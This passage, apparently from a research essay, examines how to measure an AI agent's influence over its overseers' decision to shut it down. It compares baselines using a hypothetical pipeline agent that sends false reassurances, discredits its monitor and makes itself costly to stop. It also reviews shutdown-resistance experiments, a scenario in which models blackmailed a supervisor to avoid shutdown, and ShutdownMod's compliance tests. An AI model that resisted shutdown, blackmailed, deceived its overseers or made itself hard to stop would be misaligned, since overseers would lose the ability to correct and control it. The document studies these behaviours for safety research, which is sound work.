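Hubinger and colleagues remain pessimistic about the approach. The model might suspect that somebody had tampered with the generator, and the people in the predicted world might suspect that they were in a simulation because they had seen an unlikely number come up. A more serious worry is that other AI systems may predict what the model would have said and tell people, so that its unread output still affects the world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think it is probably necessary to ask the model about worlds with no powerful AI, or about the past.

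That is a reasonable fallback for their purpose of getting useful predictions. For shutdown, it would lead back to full absence, because a world without powerful AI has no decision about shutting any down. Other systems that speak for the agent have to be dealt with one by one.

### Withholding outputs at random

Suppose a company wants to use erasure events to measure its agent's influence on the shutdown decision. Its overseers commit in advance to decide without the agent's outputs in a random 5% of cases. The draw has to come after the agent has finished the week's work and written its report. If the agent learned of the draw earlier, it could behave differently in the weeks when its outputs would be ignored, and W would no longer be the same.

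The overseers shouldn't learn of the draw too early either. Robins and colleagues make a similar point about a study in which patients choose whether to take a drug and some have access to a clinic that treats its side effects. Patients who know about the clinic may choose differently, so they have to choose before they learn about it. Overseers who knew on Monday that Friday's report wouldn't reach them might watch the monitor more closely all week.

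Withholding reports reduces safety. Over 200 decisions about an honest agent, the 5% rule withholds about ten reports, and on average one of those weeks will have an unflagged fault. In that week, the probability of shutdown falls from 0.9 to 0.1. But the overseers can record their decision, open the report and decide again, whereas an oracle's erased answer must stay unread. The first decision provides the measurement and the second protects the company, though overseers who know they will decide again may take less care over the first.

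Ten cases are also very few. If the probability of shutdown without outputs is 0.18, the standard error of the rate among ten decisions (roughly, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 10) ≈ 0.12

For the agent that always reports "all is well", the gap we want to detect is 0.045. With ten withheld reports, there is a 44% chance that the overseers shut the agent down at most once. The measured baseline would then be 0 or 0.1, below the agent's actual 0.135, so the false reports would seem to have made shutdown more likely.

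If the company withheld 5% of reports, it would need about 6,100 decisions for the gap to be even twice its standard error. Withholding half of them would reduce that to about 1,050 decisions, but the company would then withhold about 525 reports instead of about 305. A company that runs thousands of similar agents could collect that many decisions quickly, while one that reviews a single agent every week would need more than a century at the 5% rate.

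A second panel of overseers would make better use of each case. The first panel sees the agent's outputs, and its decision takes effect. The second panel sees everything the first does, including the flags, except those outputs, and only records what it would have decided. This is about as close as a company can get to a twin network with real people. If the panels' decisions are otherwise independent, about 280 cases are enough for the gap to reach twice its standard error. The second panel takes staff time and must not talk to the first, and its members may decide less carefully because their decisions have no effect.

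### What counts as an output

All these calculations depend on knowing what belongs to O. A reasonable rule is to include anything whose content the agent chooses and which the overseers see or hear before they decide. This clearly covers the weekly report and the agent's replies to questions, so withholding the report while letting the overseers interview the agent would repeat the mistake of asking the second oracle.

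Logs need more care, because they often look like neutral records. Suppose the monitor finds faults by reading a log that the agent writes itself, and the agent leaves out enough error messages that the monitor flags a quarter of faults instead of half. It also sends its usual false report. Flags now come in 5% of weeks, so the probability of shutdown is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

If we withhold only the report and leave the log in place, the baseline is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, and the measured influence is −0.0475, about the same as before. Against the baseline of 0.18 that an untouched log would give, the influence is −0.0875. Classifying the log as part of W therefore removes nearly half of the agent's influence from the measurement.

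Deleting the log would leave the monitor with nothing to read, so it is better for another program to keep it. The operating system's records of the agent's actions are part of the evidence about W, and the overseers should have them with or without the agent's outputs.

Work products are harder to classify. Overseers who inspect the cleaned data are looking at W, but the agent chose every entry and may have arranged the tables to look tidier than they are. Removing the data from their view would remove legitimate evidence about how well the agent works, while leaving it in would let the agent influence them through it. A partial answer is to replace the product with a measurement of it, such as an error rate from a check that the agent neither wrote nor can predict. If the agent's whole job is to write briefings for its overseers, there may be no way to separate its work from its outputs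 to them.

The agent can also influence the overseers through other people. It might write to an engineer, who then assures the overseers that all is well. Removing the agent's own messages to the overseers leaves this assurance in place. We could remove the assurance too, but the engineer may also have repaired something because of the message, and output removal keeps that repair because it is part of W. The baseline then needs an engineer who received the message when making the repair but never received it when advising the overseers.

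Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) notes that it can make a path-specific effect impossible to calculate even when the causal graph is fully known. The solution, as with cigarettes, is to split the message into its parts. If the agent has to send repair requests and status reports separately, the company can deliver the request, hold back the report, and let the engineer say whatever the repair alone would have led them to say.

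## Does removing only the outputs solve the problem?

If only the agent's outputs are removed, the overseers' decision has a probability in the baseline. In the pipeline, the honest agent then passes the one-sided rule and the falsely reassuring agent fails it. That result is less secure than it looks, partly because the overseers can also learn something from a missing report.

### Silence as evidence

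If the overseers expected a report and none arrived, the baseline probability of shutdown is 0.36. If no report was ever due, it is 0.18. The overseers have good reason to treat the two silences differently. The monitor misses half of all faults, so a ninth of unflagged weeks contain one (0.1 out of 0.9). Now suppose that a faulty agent fails to send its report in 40% of weeks and a sound agent in 10%. Among unflagged weeks with no report, the share with a fault is

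(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 1/3

The missing report triples the probability of a fault, so it makes sense for the overseers to be three times as likely to stop the agent (0.3 instead of 0.1).

Compared with the baseline of 0.36, honest reports lower the probability of shutdown by 0.14 and false reassurances lower it by 0.225. Both agents therefore fail the one-sided rule, but the honest agent fails only because its silence would have alarmed people.

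The best reply is to withhold reports by a random draw that the overseers know about, because the draw is not evidence of a fault. But this works only if the overseers disregard the silence. Suppose they agree to, but keep a quarter of their original suspicion and shut down an unflagged agent with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1. The baseline is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.225. The honest agent's shutdown probability is 0.22, so it again seems to prevent its own shutdown.

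For some purposes 0.36 is the right figure. An empty output can mean that the agent sent nothing or that its message never got through. If the agent skipped a report it owed, that was an act, and the overseers' alarm is one of its effects. The lower figure is right for measuring how a report's content affects the decision.

A current proposal for safe AI also uses silence as its baseline. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only estimates probabilities and has no stake in the effects of its estimates. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm, p, both for giving the answer and for abstaining. It blocks the answer if the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), are higher for answering than for abstaining by more than a set threshold.

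Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an answer would leave a 2% chance of harm. If abstaining would leave a 1% chance, the excess is about 0.70 and the guardrail blocks the answer. If people depend on the system for warnings, and abstaining would leave a 5% chance, the excess is about −0.95 and the guardrail allows the answer. Abstaining is a sensible baseline for a guardrail because it is what the system would do instead of answering. It is less suitable for measuring interference, where an honest agent would be counted as interfering because its silence would have caused alarm.

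### Removing honest evidence

The figures that separated the two agents, +0.04 for honest reports and −0.045 for false ones, are averages over all weeks, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the falsely reassuring agent also reports a fault in about one of every fifteen weeks when there is none. Its overall probability of shutdown rises from 0.135 to the baseline of 0.18, so its measured influence is 0, even though it still hides every fault that the monitor misses.

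To prevent this, an evaluator can compare like with like. There are three types of week:

| Type of week | Share of weeks | Honest agent | Agent that always reports "all is well" | Outputs removed, no report expected | Outputs removed, report expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, flagged | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fault, not flagged | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No fault | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

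For each type, we take the difference between the agent's probability of shutdown and the baseline, ignore its sign, and weight it by the share of weeks. That gives a two-sided gap. For a one-sided gap, we count only the types of week in which the agent lowers the probability. With no report expected, the honest agent's two-sided gap is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12

The first term comes from admitting unflagged faults, and the second comes from truthfully reassuring the overseers in weeks without faults. An agent that sends nothing is included for comparison.

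| Agent | No report expected, two-sided | No report expected, one-sided | Report expected, two-sided | Report expected, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Always reports "all is well" | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the two-sided measure, the deceiver scores as interfering less than the honest agent under both baselines, whatever the fault rate. If n is the probability of shutdown after silence, the honest agent's gap from the baseline exceeds the deceiver's by the share of unflagged faults times (0.9 + 0.05 − 2n). That is positive whenever n is below 0.475, so honesty moves the overseers further from the baseline than lying does unless silence leads to shutdown more than about half as often as a confession does.

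Counting only reductions, on the grounds that admitting a fault is no offence, puts the agents in the right order, but only narrowly, at 0.04 against 0.045. The difference equals the share of unflagged faults times (n − 0.05). It is 0.005 if no report was expected and 0.025 if one was. Overseers' suspicion of a missing report therefore helps here, although it caused the problem in the previous comparison. If overseers learn to ignore missing reports, the honest agent's average looks better, but the lie becomes harder to detect.

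The margin is small because overseers who hear nothing are hardly better off than overseers who hear a lie. In a week with an unflagged fault, lying lowers the probability of shutdown by 0.05 compared with silence and by 0.85 compared with telling the truth. Most of the harm comes from the agent's failure to admit the fault, and a baseline without the agent's outputs contains no admission either.

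An evaluator who plants faults in a test pipeline can improve on this reply, because they know which weeks are sound. Both agents' one-sided gaps include 0.04 from true reassurance in sound weeks, which the overseers should welcome. If the evaluator leaves those weeks out, the honest agent scores 0 and the deceiver 0.005, so any reduction identifies the deceiver. This works only in tests, because in ordinary use nobody has a list of the faults that the monitor missed.

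Outside such tests, a further worry is that an agent that sends nothing has no gap on any of the four measures (last row of the table), so a penalty based on them would favour blank reports over honest ones. Removing outputs is therefore safer for auditing an agent than for scoring it during training.

### Influence through the work

Because output removal holds the agent's work fixed, any influence that passes through the work drops out of the subtraction. Suppose the honest agent rebuilds the pipeline so that the payroll depends on it. It still reports truthfully, but overseers with evidence of a fault now stop it with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, because stopping it would delay everyone's wages. Its probability of shutdown falls from 0.22 to

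0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

That is almost as large a fall as false reports would have produced. With the outputs removed, the same overseers face the same payroll problem, and the baseline is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

The measured influence is exactly 0. The two-sided gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08, so the agent appears to interfere less after it entangles itself with the payroll.

One argument for removing only the outputs is that much of the influence an agent has through its work is legitimate. An honest agent that halves its fault rate lowers its probability of shutdown to 0.135, and that isn't interference. If the baseline removed the effects of the work too, it would treat this repair and the payroll scheme alike. Better work gives the overseers a good reason to keep the agent, whereas the payroll scheme only makes stopping the agent expensive. A difference between two probabilities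 can't distinguish these cases.

So there is a good case for keeping the work in the baseline. The drawback is that a measured influence of 0 doesn't show whether the agent has made itself hard to stop. A company has to check that separately, for instance by stopping the agent for an hour on a quiet day and seeing what breaks.

### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes a more basic objection to asking a predictor how likely an event is on the assumption that somebody deletes the answer or that it has no effect. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption is false. If the event depends on what the reader comes to believe, Heitzig argues, the answer "describes the wrong world".

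The profit forecasts in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment show what he means. The network's forecast of 6 was right for a world in which nobody saw it, but investors did see it, and the company earned 7.8.

Heitzig attributes such questions to Yoshua Bengio, Damiano Fornasiere and their co-authors, but he criticises a simpler version than the one they now propose. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking the predictor how likely an event would be if the predictor answered q, for different values of q. Each question concerns a world in which the predictor gives that answer, so nobody has to imagine that the answer vanished. They say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues also describe a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own released answers.

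The objection matters more for forecasts than for baselines. Someone who wants to know what will happen needs a forecast about the world in which people read it. A baseline is supposed to describe a situation that didn't occur, so that we can subtract it from the one that did. Even for some forecasts, the world in which nobody reads them can be the right one to describe. Holtman points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that readers will act on and thereby make false.

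However, a question about what would happen under some condition may have no definite answer if nobody ever makes that condition true. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y)/P(X), so if a predictor is certain that people will read its answer, the probability of anything given that they don't is 0 divided by 0. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper about the Scientist AI, acknowledges that the conditional probabilities such a system should compute are undefined in some special cases, but regards these cases as avoidable.

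Real erasure events avoid this problem. If a random draw withholds the report in 5% of weeks, the supposition that nobody reads it is true in those weeks, and real overseers decide without it. Full absence can't be produced this way, because no draw can create a week in which the overseers decide about an agent that never existed.

In a week when the overseers read the report, nobody observes what they would have decided without it. The weeks when the report is withheld provide only an average, which is enough to audit an agent over many decisions but not to determine whether it interfered with a particular one.

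A draw also can't recall messages that the overseers read weeks ago. Take the falsely reassuring agent after its campaign to make them distrust the monitor. They then stop a flagged agent with probability 0.4, and the overall probability of shutdown is 0.085. If the draw withholds this week's report, the probability is

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13

and the measured influence is −0.045, the same as before the campaign. Against overseers who had never heard from the agent, whose probability is 0.18, the influence is −0.095. Withholding one report therefore misses more than half of the effect. A panel that has never seen any of the agent's messages would catch it, provided that nobody on the panel has absorbed the idea from colleagues.

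Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the oracle's best answer stays the same when it gives no answer. For example, if the question is whether the overseers will stop an unflagged pipeline agent this week, "no" is the best answer when the probability of a stop is 0.1, and still is if a reassuring forecast lowers that probability to 0.05. Heitzig's objection has little force for a yes-or-no forecast like this one, but it applies fully if somebody wants the probability itself.

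### An alternative that still needs silence

In Heitzig's own proposal, the question is still about the world in which people read the answer. In that world, several answers may each come true once announced. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that number come true, and so would announcing 0.8, though precariously. A predictor that picks one of these numbers is making a choice about the founder's future, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use that choice for its own ends.

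Heitzig therefore has the predictor report a set of probabilities, fixed by a rule. Let f(C) be the probability that the event happens if the predictor announces the set C. A reader might narrow C down to any smaller set C′ and act on that. Heitzig requires C to consist of exactly the values f(C′) that can result, and chooses the smallest such set. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists, so the predictor has nothing left to choose. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote picking the consistent prediction that commits to the least about the future.

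The empty set is a subset of every set, so f(∅), the outcome if the predictor refuses to answer, belongs to every set that qualifies. Heitzig treats it as a baseline without information. He restricts answers to intervals and assumes that the outcome rises continuously with the announced number, and that announcing a range never produces an outcome beyond those its members would produce. The answer is then the interval from the baseline to the value reached by announcing the baseline, then announcing the resulting outcome, and so on.

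The company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example earns 6 without a forecast. A published forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 leads to 8.88, and the sequence approaches 10.5. If we carry Heitzig's result over from probabilities to profits, the interval would run from 6 to 10.5, with the world where no one reads the forecast at the lower end.

So his method still uses silence as a baseline, and how people interpret silence can change the answer completely. In the startup example, 0.8 is a threshold. If investors' response to a refusal gives the startup a 0.4 chance, repeated asking leads down to 0.1, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4. If they take the refusal as a good sign and the chance is 0.85, the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.9. When people expect an answer, they usually learn something from a refusal, as the pipeline's 0.36 and 0.18 illustrate.

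### A missing agent that overseers believe in

Removing only the outputs is one kind of partial absence. Another is to remove everything except the overseers' belief that the agent is running. The overseers then decide whether to stop an agent that isn't there.

Removing only the agent's outputs is like giving a placebo in a drug trial, where participants believe they may be taking the drug. In the pipeline, a missing agent causes no faults, so the monitor flags nothing. If no report was ever due, the overseers shut the imaginary agent down with probability 0.10 every week.

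| Agent | Probability of shutdown | Influence compared with the missing agent (0.10) | Influence compared with output removal (0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.22 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Always reports "all is well" | 0.135 | +0.035 | −0.045 |

The falsely reassuring agent now seems to make its own shutdown more likely, because the comparison counts evidence from the agent's own faults as the agent's influence. It therefore passes the one-sided rule. The monitor's flags raise the probability of shutdown by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08, and the false reports lower it by only 0.045. An agent that lied every week and was faulty in about 12% of weeks would match the baseline.

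Although the agent caused the faults, a rule against interference shouldn't give it credit for producing evidence of them, because the overseers ought to act on that evidence. The baseline is also hard to set up. If nobody cleans the data, the overseers will soon notice that something is wrong, and if somebody else cleans it, the overseers are judging a replacement's work under the agent's name.

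### An agent that nobody knows about

We could instead keep the agent's work and remove both its outputs and the overseers' belief that it exists. The agent then runs unseen, as in the sealed box that Armstrong and Levinstein recommended to hide whether the AI was active. Overseers who don't know about an agent can't decide whether to shut it down, so the original difficulty returns even though the agent exists.

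The monitor still works, and a flag might lead the overseers to stop whatever is running in the pipeline. Suppose they would do so with probability 0.9. The baseline then contains a decision only in the tenth of weeks that have a flag. As in Rubin's trial, where only patients who would live either way had a well-defined treatment effect, we can compare the two situations only in flagged weeks. In those weeks the honest agent and the deceiver are both stopped with probability 0.9, so both have a gap of 0. But a lie matters only in the weeks without a flag, when the baseline has no decision to compare with.

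### The trade-off

The baselines differ in which parts of the agent they keep:

| Baseline | Agent's work | Agent's outputs | Overseers' belief | Probability of shutdown | Influence left uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | The agent's own | All of it |
| Output removal | Kept | Removed | Kept | 0.18 | Through the work and the belief |
| Missing agent that overseers believe in | Removed | Removed | Kept | 0.10 | Through the belief |
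| Agent that nobody knows about | Kept | Removed | Removed | 0.9 in flagged weeks, otherwise none | Everything in unflagged weeks |
| Full absence | Removed | Removed | Removed | None | No measurement is possible |

Keeping more of the agent gives a firmer decision and a narrower measurement. To see where the limit lies, write p(W, O, B) for the probability of shutdown given the work, outputs and belief, with ∅ for a part that we remove. The influence of the work and outputs together splits into two steps:

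p(W, O, B) − p(∅, ∅, B) = [p(W, O, B) − p(W, ∅, B)] + [p(W, ∅, B) − p(∅, ∅, B)]

For the honest agent this is 0.12 = 0.04 + 0.08, and for the deceiver it is 0.035 = −0.045 + 0.08. A third step would remove the belief, but it would need the probability that overseers shut down an agent they have never heard of, which doesn't exist. The sum therefore can't account for the agent's full absence. Stopping at the second step doesn't help either, because it adds the same 0.08 to both agents, which hides the lie by making the deceiver's negative value positive.

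No baseline can capture the effect of the overseers knowing that there is an agent. That gap is tolerable for a rule against interference, since an agent doesn't interfere with a decision merely by existing. Stopping after the first step seems the best choice, as long as somebody examines the work by other means.

Output removal, as defined so far, keeps whatever the overseers actually believe, so it can miss interference when the agent has deceived them. Suppose the agent leads them to think that it has already stopped. They hold no review, and the agent keeps running with a shutdown probability of 0. The baseline keeps their false belief, so it has no review either, and its shutdown probability is also 0. If the overseers in the baseline instead believe the truth, the shutdown probability there is 0.18, so the agent has lowered it by 0.18.

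## What do shutdown experiments compare with?

The probabilities in the pipeline example are invented, but researchers have run experiments on shutdown. Each experiment has a baseline, though it is usually unstated. Most record only the agent's behaviour, not any decision by an overseer.

### A shutdown that runs from a script

Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, with each new problem obtained by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

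Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown, but by different amounts in different models. With an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, while Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda also told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to run the command. Resistance disappeared, even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them.

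Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the original result. The models' task could not cause significant harm, the result came from a single study of a single task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and better instructions removed it in the follow-up. The third reason is weaker because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 until they were told to comply.

In this test, the designers decided on the shutdown before the model started work. If the model carries on as instructed, the script always stops it, so the baseline probability of shutdown is 1 and the resistance rate is how much the model lowers that probability. A model could tamper with the script, but it had nobody to persuade. The test can therefore measure whether models comply with a shutdown, but not whether they influence the decision to order one.

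### A supervisor who has already decided

The best-known scenario from 2025 does include a supervisor. Thorstad recounts that Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

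These percentages count messages and don't measure how often a supervisor would give in. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses the same kind of scenario and also scores the model's message. Another language model rates the message's resistance from 0 to 10 and classifies its main strategy, which ranges from accepting the shutdown through professional appeals and deception to explicit blackmail.

The blackmail scenario has an unusually firm baseline. The supervisor has already decided to shut the agent down at 5 p.m., so without the agent's message the probability of shutdown is close to 1. Suppose that half of all supervisors would give in to blackmail. An agent that blackmails in 96% of runs, and otherwise accepts the shutdown, would then lower that probability by about 0.48. The supervisor was not expecting a message, so its absence would not cause alarm the way a missing weekly report would.

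Output removal therefore works best when the decision comes before the output, because we then know what the overseers decided without the message. In the pipeline, the report comes first, so the company has to withhold it or ask the overseers to decide provisionally before they open it. Even a decision made before the output may reflect older messages from the agent, and people sometimes change their minds without any prompting.

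According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. In the longer technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain why a score of zero can mislead. Training a model on scenarios similar to the test lowered its rate of misconduct there but did not improve its behaviour on a separate automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, blackmailed at a rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training ones. Other methods, such as training the model to give users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas, generalised better.

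### Requests that arrive at a random moment

Tests on models from 2026 also focus on compliance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at a randomly chosen point and inserts a request to stop. The recordings come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with AI). Seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six versions of the request and ten positions make 63,000 tests.

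The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a cryptographic signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance. The share of non-compliant replies was 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

Biyani and colleagues also ran two variations. In one, they took away the signature check. In the other, which also lacked the check, they planted a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. No operator had asked for anything in that case, so stopping was the mistake. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

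| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | No valid stop with signature check | Non-compliance without signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
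| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The planted requests are a valuable control because, without them, an agent that stopped whenever anyone mentioned shutdown would get a perfect compliance score. A compliant agent should stop when its overseers ask and keep going when they haven't. When there was no signature to check, most models that did well on one of these did badly on the other.

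The third column adds replies in which the agent neither stopped nor did anything counted as resistance, for example because the reply was empty or malformed. Biyani and colleagues record these as "no decision". Across all seven models, 9.7% of replies on Terminal-Bench 2 contained no valid stop, compared with a non-compliance rate of 3.6%. How to count a missing decision therefore matters even in a test where the agent exists, although here the missing decision is the agent's.

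Agents did not always comply, even after confirming that a request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the agent had checked the signature and received confirmation. Some agents put the task first, and some took a warning about their budget as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

None of this measures the agent's influence over the shutdown decision, because the request arrives whatever the agent has done. The recording may even come from a different model. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The pipeline agent that always reports "all is well" could also pass, since the harm occurs before anyone asks it to stop.

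They suggest that future tests let agents affect whether and when a request is sent, for instance by putting the shutdown mechanism where the agent can tamper with it, as Schlatter and colleagues did. Such a test would detect sabotage, but to detect persuasion it would also need to include someone the agent could persuade.

### People who choose whether to switch off a robot

The closest thing to a measurement of influence on a shutdown decision is older than today's language models. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week's activities and playing a question-and-answer game. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked.

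For 43 of the participants, the robot objected, beginning with "No! Please do not switch me off!" For the other 42 it stayed silent. Thirteen people left the objecting robot on, but only one left the silent robot on. The probability that someone tried to switch it off was therefore 30/43, or about 0.70, with the objection, and 41/42, or about 0.98, without it. The objection's influence was

0.70 − 0.98 = −0.28

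with a standard error of about 0.07.

This experiment applies output removal to a single message, the robot's objection to being switched off. All the participants had worked with a real robot and knew that it was on. Those who heard no objection learned nothing from its absence, because they had no reason to expect one. Some of those who left the robot on said that it didn't want to be switched off, or that they felt sorry for it. Half of the participants had met a chatty version that told jokes and talked about its birthday, but this had no significant effect on whether they switched it off.

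An earlier experiment shows why the silent group matters. As IEEE Spectrum describes it, people played a game with a robot for about eight minutes and were then told to switch it off, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot immediately begged for its life. There was apparently no group whose robot kept quiet, so the results can show how the robot's intelligence or agreeableness affected people's hesitation, but not how the begging affected it.

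Horstmann and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to AI agents and their overseers. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot, and its words were scripted, so the study measured how people respond to a plea, not what an agent would choose to say. The participants also weren't responsible for the robot and had no particular reason to stop it. Overseers with evidence of a fault might be less likely to be swayed by a plea.

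### Comparison groups in studies of advice

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study with a language model whose overseers decide whether to shut it down, but research on AI advice and persuasion offers some useful designs.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, with real money at stake. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Those who received advice stated a non-binding preference before the conversation and made their decision after it. According to the paper's full title, neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money.

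This design is useful for studying shutdown because it records a decision before the agent gives its advice. But its control group decided only once, so comparing final decisions mixes the effect of the advice with any effect of having already stated a preference. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. A control group that decides twice without any advice would separate the two effects.

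The control group in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) talks to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic instead of having no conversation. Overseers in a shutdown experiment could similarly hear from the agent about an unrelated matter, so that the lack of a message wouldn't worry them. But a pleasant conversation could itself make them reluctant to stop the agent.

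### A test of influence on the decision

We can combine these designs into an experiment on the pipeline agent:

1. The experimenters plant a fault that the monitor misses, so that they know the overseers have good reason to stop the agent.
2. The agent learns that a review is coming and writes whatever report it chooses.
3. The overseers make a provisional decision before they read anything from the agent.
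4. A random draw, which the overseers know about, assigns them to read the report, an unrelated message from the agent, or nothing.
5. All the overseers decide again, and within the experiment this second decision takes effect.

Suppose that 13% of the overseers in each of two groups provisionally decide to shut the agent down. One group then reads a false report that all is well, and its share falls to 5%. The other group reads nothing, and its share falls to 10% because a few people reconsider. The first group's share fell by 8 percentage points, but 3 of those points would have been lost anyway, so the report's influence is −5 points. Without the group that read nothing, the experimenters would have overstated the influence by more than half.

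If they compare only the final decisions, about 220 overseers in each of those two groups are enough for a gap of 0.05 to reach twice its standard error. An effect as large as the one Horstmann and colleagues found would need far fewer. The experiment should also include sound pipelines, so that an agent can't do well by confessing to a fault every time.

Using language models as the overseers would be much cheaper. It would also allow a true twin-network comparison, because the experimenters could run the same simulated overseer with and without the report, using the same random numbers. But experiments with simulated overseers can only show how models respond. A model may not show pity for a robot as a person might, and may be persuaded by bad arguments that a person would reject.

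The agent under test should also be unable to tell that the review is an experiment. In *ShutdownMod*, two language models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. After the shutdown exchange, their average estimate was 0.975 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.788 for the recorded developer sessions. Transcripts from real use averaged 0.807, so the recorded sessions looked about as natural. An experiment on influence could start from such a session, let the agent continue the work, and have a simulated overseer take over from the developer when the review is due.

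## Can interference be judged without imagining the agent away?

Every baseline so far removes the agent, its work or what it tells its overseers. Other writers leave the agent as it is and vary the shutdown request, the wish behind it or the overseers' preferences, then look at how the agent's behaviour or the outcome changes.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define "shutdown instructability", a version of corrigibility that depends only on behaviour. Let H be the overseers' request and S what the agent and any sub-agents then do, with 0 meaning shutdown in both cases. U is how well things turn out for the overseers, U_stop is how well they would turn out if the agent stopped, and k is everything the overseers know when they decide. There are three conditions:

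- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If somebody sets the request to "shut down", the agent certainly stops.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | k] < E[U_stop | k], then H = 0. The overseers request shutdown whenever stopping has the higher expected value, given what they know. They may also request it at other times.
- **Caution:** E[U_stop] ≥ 0. Stopping the agent does no harm on average.

An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and its overseers are vigilant with probability 1. Carey and Everitt prove that the overseers can then expect a value of at least 0. If carrying on looks worse than stopping, vigilant overseers ask the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Caution makes stopping harmless, so the bound holds in both cases.

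Obedience uses an intervention so that an agent can't pass by preventing requests. The *ShutdownMod* tests roughly carry out this intervention, and running them doesn't require knowing what anyone would have decided without the agent.

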